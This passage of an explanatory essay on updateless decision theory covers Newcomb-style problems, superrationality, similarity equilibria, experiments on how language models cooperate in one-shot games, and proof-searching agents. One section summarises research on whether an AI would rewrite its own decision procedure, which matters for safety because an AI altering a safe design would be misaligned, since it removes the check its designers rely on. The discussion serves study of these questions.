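| **Caring about the other world** | Yes, if the agent believes in that world | Hardly ever |
| **Possibly being a simulation** | Yes | Unclear |
| **Rejecting theories that update** | Yes | Open question |

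Two agents may therefore both describe themselves as updateless and still act differently when they meet Omega. To count on sharing a rule, they would need to know each other's reasons as well as conclusions.

### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

If a theory leads its followers to replace it with another, that seems to count against it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask which agents would keep their own decision procedure if they could change it. Their main interest is AI safety, since a safe design is of little use if the AI has a motive to alter it. They point out that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, and prove three theorems about UDT.

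The simplest theorem is about UDT1.1. Demski and colleagues compare a robot that uses a soldering iron to alter its own circuits with one that only pretends to and then behaves as the altered robot would. They assume that every policy that involves rewriting has a matching policy with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, and that the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. The two policies are then worth the same. UDT1.1 compares all policies, so it never ranks one with rewriting strictly above every policy without it. The theorem needs some fairness assumption, because an environment could punish agents for not rewriting themselves.

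Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. A UDT1.1 agent chooses all its actions in one calculation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one to make a good decision. A UDT1.0 agent decides as it goes along, but it can have good reason to rewrite itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and chooses again after learning that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If its prior makes it likely that it will press red on the other occasion, it presses red. It would do better to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent. Another theorem shows that a UDT1.0 agent has no reason to rewrite itself, assuming such coordination problems never arise.

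The last theorem lets a UDT1.0 agent reason about its future choices knowing only that UDT1.0 will make them. In return, the theorem needs stronger assumptions elsewhere. A rewrite may change only one response and can't force further rewrites, and the agent's separate choices must still fit together. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and leave open how to extend them to agents with limited computing power.

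Other theories fail similar tests. Meacham shows that EDT doesn't recommend itself when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because an EDT agent thinking about the problem in advance would prefer to follow a rule of taking one box. But failing such a test doesn't always mean the theory is flawed. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet, would do better with the rule "always bet on heads", but only because her memory will fail.

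Each of the three theorems about UDT uses a single prior to evaluate every policy. An agent that judged its procedure by what it knows after seeing heads would want to change that procedure before paying. A UDT agent never judges its procedure that way, so it has no motive to change it. The theorems support the claim that UDT is consistent, but a critic who rejects the prior as the standard can accept all three.

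### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely on the grounds that agents who follow it get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. If two agents are already in the same situation, the one that updates usually does better, but the updateless agent often does better if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into good and bad situations. The table uses a 99% accurate predictor for the transparent boxes.

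| Problem | Advantage of updating once in the situation | Advantage of being updateless, averaged by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual mugging, after heads** | $100 | $4,950 |
| **Transparent boxes, with the million in view** | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| **Bomb, with the bomb in view** | Survival, at a cost of $100 | $100, with a 1 in 10^24 risk of death |

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that FDT agents rarely face the situations in which they do worse. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it works across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He acknowledges that he can't prove this. So the two sides mostly agree about what would happen to each kind of agent, but disagree about whether that is the right way to judge a theory.

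Agents that update can also lose money in the actual world. In a case that Arntzenius devised and Meacham describes, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It loses an average of $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and makes an average of $7. A UDT agent also bets on the Yankees, because that policy has the higher expected payoff under the prior.

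A policy's average payoff across a population also depends on the environment. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the transparent box again contains $1,000, but a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game. Those who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

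Suppose you will face one of these problems, and the original has probability *p*. With perfect predictions, a one-boxer can expect $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*), and a two-boxer can expect $1,000*p* + $1,001,000(1 − *p*). One-boxing is better only if *p* is above about 50.03%. A UDT agent would make this calculation, and would take both boxes in the original problem if it thought the Revenge game was more likely. Schwarz's case therefore refutes the claim that one-boxers always do better, but not UDT. It also shows how heavily a UDT agent's choices depend on its prior. A commenter argues that problems like the original are much more common, since people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and about each other, which may explain their cooperation without a new decision theory.

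Schwarz would use this fact to build a successful agent. If each of two prisoners cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her and can be better, so they can cooperate under CDT. An agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail even if refusing ruins it. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise.

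Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging a decision theory by how well a population would do on average if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow it, for example through education. He assumes that people have correct beliefs and that a theory affects their welfare only through what they do. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT, but the best theory is one he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent does what is best given its own circumstances. Suppose smoking would make 70% of people better off and 30% worse off. If everyone followed CDT using correct population averages, they would all smoke, including the 30% it makes worse off. Under personal decision theory, only the 70% would smoke.

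The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, perhaps from its body language or brain activity. If everyone switched from EDT to CDT, they would do better only if the switch raised the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.1 percentage points for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. A theory that always takes one box, as UDT does here, gets the same result as EDT if it has the same effect on the predictor.

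Sjölander's measure turns part of the dispute into a factual question about how predictors would respond. It also favours judging by policies, because the policy-maker chooses before anyone knows who will see heads or find a bomb. If a trillion trillion people faced Bomb, getting them all to take the left box would kill about one of them and save the others $100 each. A policy-maker might well accept that. But the person who finds the bomb isn't choosing for a population, and can reasonably ask why she should act as if she were.

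Sjölander's model covers only agents who act independently, so it doesn't apply to the giving game. The second player in that game has less reason to complain than the person who finds the bomb. It could have had 3 by giving nothing back, but it received the gift only because the first player could count on it to give something back.

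## When do agents who reason alike settle on the same rule?

The first player can count on getting something back only if it has reason to think the second player follows the same policy. The players haven't communicated, so that reason has to come from how they think. The idea that people could coordinate this way is older than UDT. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested it on twenty of his friends.

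### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints the letter he sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to reply with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", which would count as their move in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. So each would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would collect $95. Hofstadter told his friends not to consult anyone, and to maximize their own winnings rather than try to beat the others.

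Five of the first seven replies he describes were to defect. David Policansky compared the game to choosing between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate, but concluded that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected with a sigh. One of the two cooperators decided by flipping a coin. If the other friends replied in the same proportions, about fourteen of the twenty would defect and collect $43 each, and the six cooperators would collect $15 each.

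Hofstadter thought nearly all of them had missed a step. He compared the game to dividing 507 by 13. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39, though neither influences the other, because the laws of arithmetic are the same everywhere. If reasoning also determines an answer to the dilemma, all rational players will find it, so they will either all choose C or all choose D. Each player then only has to compare these two outcomes, and all choosing C is better because it pays each player $57 instead of $19. Hofstadter called players who think this way superrational.

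Policansky could accept that the problem has one right answer and that every rational player will find it, and still think the answer is D. The argument for C depends on its last step, in which a player treats the common answer as hers to choose. Demski describes this as reasoning as if you controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game, and points out that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. The step is invalid under CDT but valid under theories that include logical dependence, if the players really do reason alike.

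The postscript to Hofstadter's letter tests for this difference. He asked his friends to imagine that everyone else had already sent in an answer, and then to imagine learning that nobody had. Someone who relies on logical dependence has no reason to choose differently in the two cases, as long as she doesn't learn what the others answered, just as the schoolboy will get 39 whether the schoolgirl did her division last week or will do it tomorrow.

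Players who reason alike don't always have to act alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't contact one another. Anyone who wants the money must send a telegram, but the trillionaire pays only if exactly one telegram arrives. If all twenty make the same choice, nobody gets the money. Their best common policy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, say by rolling a twenty-sided die. Exactly one telegram will then arrive with probability (19/20)^19, or about 38%.

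### The premises

UDT allows a more exact version of Hofstadter's argument, because it specifies what an agent's choice of policy depends on. The argument has five premises:

1. All the agents use the same procedure, which picks the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior.
2. They all have the same prior and make the same estimates of what would follow from each policy.
3. They all rank the policies alike, either because they want the same things or because their roles are symmetric.
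4. If several policies tie for first place, they all break the tie the same way.
5. They all know that the first four premises are true, and know that the others know it.

The first four premises are enough to make the agents choose the same policy, because they all do the same calculation with the same numbers, like the two children dividing 507 by 13. But the policy may be bad if the fifth premise is false. Suppose two exact copies play the giving game without knowing that they are copies, and each assumes that the other's choice has nothing to do with its own. Each calculates that keeping is better, so both keep. They reach a shared rule without communicating, but both end up with nothing.

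Hofstadter tried to supply the fifth premise. His letter described the players as about equally bright, and he later wished it had also stressed that they were all very rational and were all being told so. That might not have helped, because a superrational friend should still have asked how many of the other nineteen would follow her reasoning to whichever choice it led. If *k* of them would and the rest would defect whatever she did, she would earn $3*k* by cooperating and $19 by defecting, so she should cooperate only if *k* is at least seven. If some of the rest would cooperate whatever she did, *k* might need to be higher, because she would earn $5 from each of them by defecting.

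The third premise covers two kinds of case. The copies in the green and red rooms cared about one another, so they could all use the same total. The players in the giving game each want money for themselves. Their calculations match only because the game stays the same when the two players swap places, so any policy they both follow is worth the same to each.

Exact copies satisfy the first premise by definition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which other agents could come close to satisfying it. They may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built on the same model, or they may have arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. The paper also proves that an agent whose prior favours simple worlds will expect some similarity between its own policy and its surroundings, because a world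 with similar agents takes less information to describe. But the theorem only guarantees that the expected similarity is greater than zero, so the similarity may be too small to matter in a given game.

### What updatelessness adds

Superrational players don't need to be updateless in Hofstadter's game, since they observe nothing before they choose. But suppose a fair coin picks one of two players, who may then pay 1 to give the other 3.

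A selfish player who learns it has been picked gets −1 for giving and 0 for keeping, so it keeps. It would keep even if it knew the other player was its exact copy. The copy has nothing to decide now that the coin has landed, so the picked player's choice can't be evidence of a gift in return. EDT and TDT therefore both recommend keeping.

Before the toss, the rule "whoever is picked gives" is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1 to each player, and "whoever is picked keeps" is worth 0. Updateless players judge by these figures even after the coin has landed, so they settle on the first rule, and the picked player gives.

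The example assumes that each player's choice is tied to what the other player would have done if the coin had picked that player instead. The next table drops that assumption and lists the average payoff under the prior for every combination of policies, with yours first.

| | Other would give if picked | Other would keep if picked |
|---|---|---|
| **You would give if picked** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
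| **You would keep if picked** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the giving game, divided by two. The coin game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when judged by the prior, and an updateless player who saw no link between the two policies would still keep. To an updateless player, the other player's policy still matters after the coin has landed. Logical dependence between the policies then gives both players a reason to choose the top left cell, as in the giving game against a copy.

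Giving can be the better policy even if the link between the two players' choices is imperfect. Suppose the other player would give with probability *g* if your policy is to give, and with probability *h* if your policy is to keep. A policy of giving is then worth −1/2 + 3*g*/2 and a policy of keeping is worth 3*h*/2, so giving is better if *g* exceeds *h* by more than a third.

The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If it picks you with probability *p*, the rule "whoever is picked gives" is worth 3 − 4*p* to you, so you would prefer it to a rule of keeping as long as *p* is below 3/4. Above 3/4, you would rather both of you kept, but the other player would still rather both of you gave, so the third premise fails.

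Symmetric roles don't help, however, if each player can choose a rule that mentions the players by name. Suppose they are called Ann and Bob. The rule "Ann gives if picked, and Bob keeps" is worth 1.5 to Bob and −0.5 to Ann. If Bob assumed that Ann would follow the rule he liked best, and Ann assumed that Bob would follow hers, Bob would choose this rule, Ann would choose its mirror image, and whichever of them the coin picked would keep. But if Bob reasons as Ann does, with the names reversed, he can't expect her to give while he keeps. He can only choose between both of them giving if picked and both keeping.

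### How alike do the players have to be?

Most agents will never meet an exact copy of themselves. Even two AI systems based on the same model can differ in their instructions or in the software around them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for players who are alike only to some degree.

They consider symmetric games, in which the payoffs don't depend on who is who. Suppose all *n* players follow a strategy *s*, and one of them thinks about switching to another strategy, *s*′. In a Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others will stay with *s*. Here she assumes that each of them will switch with her with probability *b*, and stay with *s* otherwise. The strategy *s* is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain from any such switch. (The full definition allows a different *b* for each pair of players.)

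When *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone always switches together, so *s* is judged only by how well it would do if everyone followed it. Exact copies must therefore play the best symmetric profile, which is the best outcome they can reach if they all use the same strategy. Everyone gets the same payoff in any such outcome, so the one that is best for each player is also best for the group. Economists call a related idea Kantian equilibrium.

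In the giving game, each player gets 2 if both give. A player who switches to keeping gets 0 if the other switches too and 3 if the other still gives, which is worth 3(1 − *b*) on average. Giving is therefore stable if 2 is at least 3(1 − *b*), which means *b* is at least 1/3. If both players keep, each gets 0, and a switch to giving is worth 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1 on average. This is positive when *b* is above 1/3, so keeping is then no longer stable.

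Earlier, EDT recommended giving only if the other player was more than two thirds likely to match your choice. That threshold is equivalent to *b* = 1/3, because *b* measures how much your choice changes the probability that the other player gives. When the other player is two thirds likely to match you, they give with probability 2/3 if you give and 1/3 if you keep, a difference of 1/3.

Hofstadter's friends would have needed to be more alike than that. If everyone is cooperating, a player who switches to D expects 5(1 − *b*) + *b* from each opponent. If *b* is above 1/2, this is less than the $3 she gets now. But she could instead defect with a small probability. Each time she defected, she would gain $2 from an opponent who still cooperated, while each defection by an opponent would cost her $3. For this switch to be unprofitable, *b* has to be at least 2/3.

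Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much players can lose by being less than exact copies. Let *R* be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In any similarity equilibrium, each player gets at least what she would get if everyone followed the best common strategy, minus

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1)).

To see why, suppose a player considers switching to the best common strategy. If she switches, all *n* − 1 others do too with probability *b*^(*n*−1), and she gets the best common payoff. Otherwise, she gets at most *R* less than that. Her expected payoff from switching is therefore at least the best common payoff minus *R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1)). In equilibrium she can't gain by switching, so she must already be getting at least this much.

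In the giving game, *R* is 4, so players with *b* = 0.9 can't lose more than 0.4. They actually lose nothing, because giving is the only equilibrium at that value of *b*. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of players grows. With twenty players and *b* = 0.95, it allows a loss of up to 62% of *R*.

Many games are less demanding than this worst case. In a public goods game, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and every player receives an equal share of the total contributions times a multiplier, say 1.5. Kundu and colleagues show that contributing is the only equilibrium once *b* is above a threshold. For a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 1/2 with three players and never exceeds 2/3 for any number of players.

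Being alike can also rule out a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if they both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting hares is a Nash equilibrium, but it stops being a similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 3/5, because a hunter who switches to the stag can then expect the other to join often enough to average more than 3. However, Kundu and colleagues construct a game that has no similarity equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

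This formalism deals with players who choose at the same time, before observing anything, and doesn't involve updatelessness. If the coin in the earlier example has already picked you, giving isn't profitable for any value of *b*, because the other player has no choice that could change along with yours. To apply the definition to the coin game, you first have to calculate the payoffs from the prior probabilities, as an updateless player would, and the threshold is then 1/3 again.

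The definition also takes *b* as given. The earlier model in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) likewise assumes that the players receive a reliable signal of how different their policies are. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of how some agents behave. They doubt that they can settle whether an ideal agent should behave that way, since causal decision theorists would disagree.

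### How people play

When people play a prisoner's dilemma only once, about 37% cooperate on average, according to meta-analyses cited by Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play once, in one of four versions of the game that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. The share who cooperated rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased.

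Players who thought of themselves as alike would behave this way, because a higher payoff from mutual cooperation lowers the value of *b* at which cooperating is stable. But people who just like to return kindness would too. They cooperate more often when they expect the other player to cooperate, and the participants expected more cooperation in the versions where players cooperated more.

An older experiment offers better evidence about how people reason. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, varied what participants knew about the other player's move. Many competed when they knew the move, whether the other player had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This is odd if you think your choice has no bearing on the other player's, because someone who would compete whatever she learned should also compete without learning it.

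Shafir and Tversky attribute the pattern to a failure to think through each possibility, and interpret Newcomb's problem in the same way. In *Evidential equilibria*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) argue that people in one-shot games often treat their own action as evidence of what others will do. On that view, a participant who doesn't know the other player's move can take her own decision to cooperate as a sign that the other has cooperated too. Once she knows the move, her decision is no longer evidence of it, so she competes.

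That is how an EDT agent would behave if it thought the other player was like itself. In the giving game played in turn, an updateless agent would give after seeing a copy of itself give. Shafir and Tversky's participants were in a similar position when they knew the other player had cooperated, but many of them competed. If we assume that either player could have been the one to find out, people who cooperate without knowing the other's choice seem to be reasoning evidentially rather than updatelessly.

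### How language models play

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, suit the theory better than Hofstadter's friends did, since two players can run on the same model. But *CoopEval* (2026) finds that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models would cooperate if told how similar the other player was. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. The researchers asked each model to maximize its own points and told it that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own. They defined this similarity as how alike the two were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic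 problem. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | From never at 0% to always at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Rose to a peak of 70% at 80% similarity, then fell to zero |
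| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Never cooperated |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed its choices at every level and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

Six of the nine models responded roughly as the similarity equilibrium predicts. In this game, switching from mutual defection to cooperation is worth 2*b* and staying is worth 1, so the predicted threshold is *b* = 50%. Gemini switched sharply at about that level when the researchers set it to reason at length. The researchers also raised the payoff from mutual cooperation, which lowered the predicted threshold to 20% in one version and 10% in another. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

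The models' written reasoning explains some of the exceptions. At 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini wrote that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and concluded that both players would defect because they reason the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave the same argument. Like Policansky, these models could state that the players will reach the same answer and still defect. But in one sample at 80% similarity, Claude calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. Those figures treat 80% similarity as an 80% chance that both players make the same choice. On that reading of "similar", cooperating is better only above 75%, so some of the variation between models may come from the wording.

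Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons given in these texts. It found that the models cited their own payoff as a reason in every scenario and seldom cited the players' total payoff. Superrational reasoning became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the texts. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer, but these texts suggest that the models cooperated mainly because they expected to earn more by doing so, which is the same motive the convergence argument relies on.

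A model might instead cooperate because it favours its own kind. When Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing against themselves rather than another AI agent, the models changed how much they contributed in a repeated public goods game. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and concluded that such effects depend on whether the model thinks the two players' policies are correlated. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. This supports the convergence argument, which requires a link between the players' decisions but doesn't require the players to be the same individual. Za and colleagues also found that identical instructions about "rationality"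 had opposite effects on different families of models, so Hofstadter's extra paragraph might not have produced agreement among these models either.

More capable models seem to favour evidential reasoning. According to Kundu and colleagues, Caspar Oesterheld and others first reported this trend in 2025, using a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, and Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents built on such models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned their moves optimally. These agents inferred how similar the other player was from a record of past play instead of being given a score. Meulemans and colleagues propose that the agents cooperate because they predict their own actions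 along with everything else, so deciding to cooperate leads them to predict that a similar partner will too.

None of these explanations requires an agent to be updateless. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory update on everything they observe and then choose as EDT recommends. Kundu and colleagues' one-shot game can't distinguish updating agents from updateless ones, because both players had the same information. The coin game would be a better test. An experimenter could tell a model that the coin has picked it and that the other player is exactly like it but has no move to make. The model would then keep if it followed EDT and give if it were updateless.

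The experiments also can't show whether cooperating is rational. Language models learn from human writing, which probably includes Hofstadter's essays and the arguments against them. If most models give Hofstadter's answer, that is no stronger evidence for his view than his friends' replies were against it.

A model cannot safely assume that other models share its policy. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, most of them over several rounds, without telling them how similar they were. The models had similar results in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model could be badly wrong even in expecting its own successor to play as it does, since the cooperation rate among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while the rate among Google's Flash models rose from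 8.3% to 56.8%.

The models in Kundu and colleagues' study often cooperated without good evidence that they were alike. In one variation, the prompt gave the source of the similarity score, which was sometimes a series of die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to how either agent reasons. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these random scores but sometimes cooperated when one reached 100%. Gemini and Claude cooperated as if the scores were meaningful. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

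Genuine similarity scores can be misleading too. The researchers compared five models' answers to questions about personality, morality and decision theory, and every pair scored at least 62%. This included GPT 5.4 mini's pairings with the other four, although it had defected at every level of stated similarity. A model that cooperated with it because of their score would get nothing.

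## How can an agent tell which other decisions depend on its own?

Thought experiments usually stipulate which other decisions depend on the agent's own. A real agent has to work this out, and if it gets this wrong, it may give to a player who gives nothing back. Dai's theory leaves this to the "mathematical intuition", which nobody has specified.

### Supposing something impossible

An agent whose program will return "keep" has to judge that choice by comparing it with what would happen if the program returned "give". But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so "this program returns 'give'" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54". An ordinary supposition, such as having missed a train, is easier to handle because you can picture a world with the same laws of nature and a slower taxi. If you suppose that 7 × 8 is 54, you could say that 7 × 9 is 61 or 63, and nothing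 determines which is right.

Conditional probabilities don't help an agent that knows itself well. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent gives probability 0 to any action it knows it won't take, so calculating what to expect from that action means dividing 0 by 0. A little uncertainty avoids this but can still mislead the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has probably been damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

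Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible, since some agents do choose A. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to decide what else would be different. An exact copy would presumably be that kind of agent too. The case of a predictor that has studied the agent's actual code is less clear, because that code doesn't choose A.

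### Choosing by proof

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, showed that an agent can reason from false suppositions and still choose well. His setup has two programs, agent() and world(). The world program runs the agent's program somewhere inside it and returns a utility. The agent can read the code of both, and it does the following:

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U".
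2. It finds the proved statement with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can easily prove that world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. It therefore takes one box. The proofs use only the code of world(), so the agent doesn't have to analyse its own reasoning.

Since the agent takes one box, the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" has a false premise, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent still can't prove this statement if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If it found a proof, it would take both boxes to get the billion, which would make the premise true and the statement false. With a sound proof system, any statement the agent acts on is true, and acting on it makes its premise true, so the agent gets the outcome it proved. The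 agent can't make this argument itself, since a consistent proof system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

An agent using this method can find logical dependence that nobody has pointed out. Suppose the other player in the giving game runs a separately written program that always returns the same answer as agent(). If the agent can prove that they match, it can also prove that giving yields 2 and keeping yields 0, so it gives. *Controlling Constant Programs* emphasizes how odd this kind of control is. The world program has no input for the agent to vary, and its output is fixed from the start. The agent controls that output only in the sense that it follows from what the agent's code returns.

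Soares and Fallenstein present a version of updateless decision theory that chooses policies. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. No computer could run it, because it has to know whether a proof of any length exists. They offer it as a definition of the best policy, but it doesn't identify one if chance affects the outcome or if the proofs it needs don't exist. Those proofs may well not exist when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

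The method can also give bad advice to other agents. Consider a program that always returns "Low" in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Because the program provably doesn't return "Medium", one can prove any claim about what it would get if it did, including that it would get 3. The method may therefore recommend "Medium". An agent applying the method to itself avoids this error, because if it proved that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would choose that policy. Slepnev likewise warns that an agent can't use his method to reason about what another agent could do.

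### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different proof-searching agent can fail at the very easy decision between taking a $5 bill and taking a $10 bill, even though it cares only about how much money it gets. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five.

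The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose you can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. According to the theorem, you can then prove P itself. Now let P be "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent will then find the proof if it searches for long enough, and it will take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
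3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this much.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't help the agent, because every step of the proof is valid. The agent believes the ten is worthless, and because it never takes the ten, the belief is never false.

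Slepnev's agent avoids the mistake in this example because it collects all the statements it can prove before choosing. One of them is that taking the ten yields 10, so the statement it acts on must list a payoff of at least 10. Since that statement is also true and only the ten yields that much, the agent takes the ten. But this works only if the agent finds the correct proof within the search limit. In a more complicated world, the best proof it finds might be spurious.

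Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A comment under Slepnev's post describes a world where action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5. The agent's mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Read as if-then claims, both statements are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. So checking whether the statements a mathematical intuition rates as likely are true isn't enough to tell whether the intuition is good.

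*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same flaw in a more sophisticated design. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a simulated market in which traders bet on them. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly, and the market cancels the bet if the agent doesn't take the action. A rich enough trader can therefore keep the agent from ever taking a good action, without losing money. One attempted remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random to test such bets.

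### Programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

Suppose two FairBots, A and B, play the giving game. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, A would run B, which would run A, and neither would ever finish. A search for proofs avoids this regress, but the outcome is still unclear, because each program gives only if it can first prove that the other does. It seems just as consistent for both to find nothing and keep. Löb's theorem rules that out. Let P be "A and B both give":

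1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then there is a proof that B gives. A finds it, so A gives.
3. There is also a proof that A gives. B finds it, so B gives.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and one can prove this from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both programs find the proofs they need and give.

Nobody can exploit a FairBot if its proof system is sound, because it gives only when the other program gives. The two programs don't need similar source code, as long as each can prove what the other will do. But a FairBot isn't a UDT agent, because it follows a rule its designer chose and never compares the expected utilities of giving and keeping. Against a program that gives to everyone, a FairBot gives and gets 2, while a UDT agent would keep and get 3.

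The argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Real programs have to stop, and one that stops too early will find no proof and defect. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough. Roughly, this works because a short proof can describe a very long search, just as the phrase "a search of a billion steps" is far shorter than a billion characters.

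These theorems cover programs that were written separately. But as Meulemans and colleagues observe, work of this kind usually assumes that agents can see each other's code or decision procedure. Few agents outside computer tournaments can do this.

### Knowing too much

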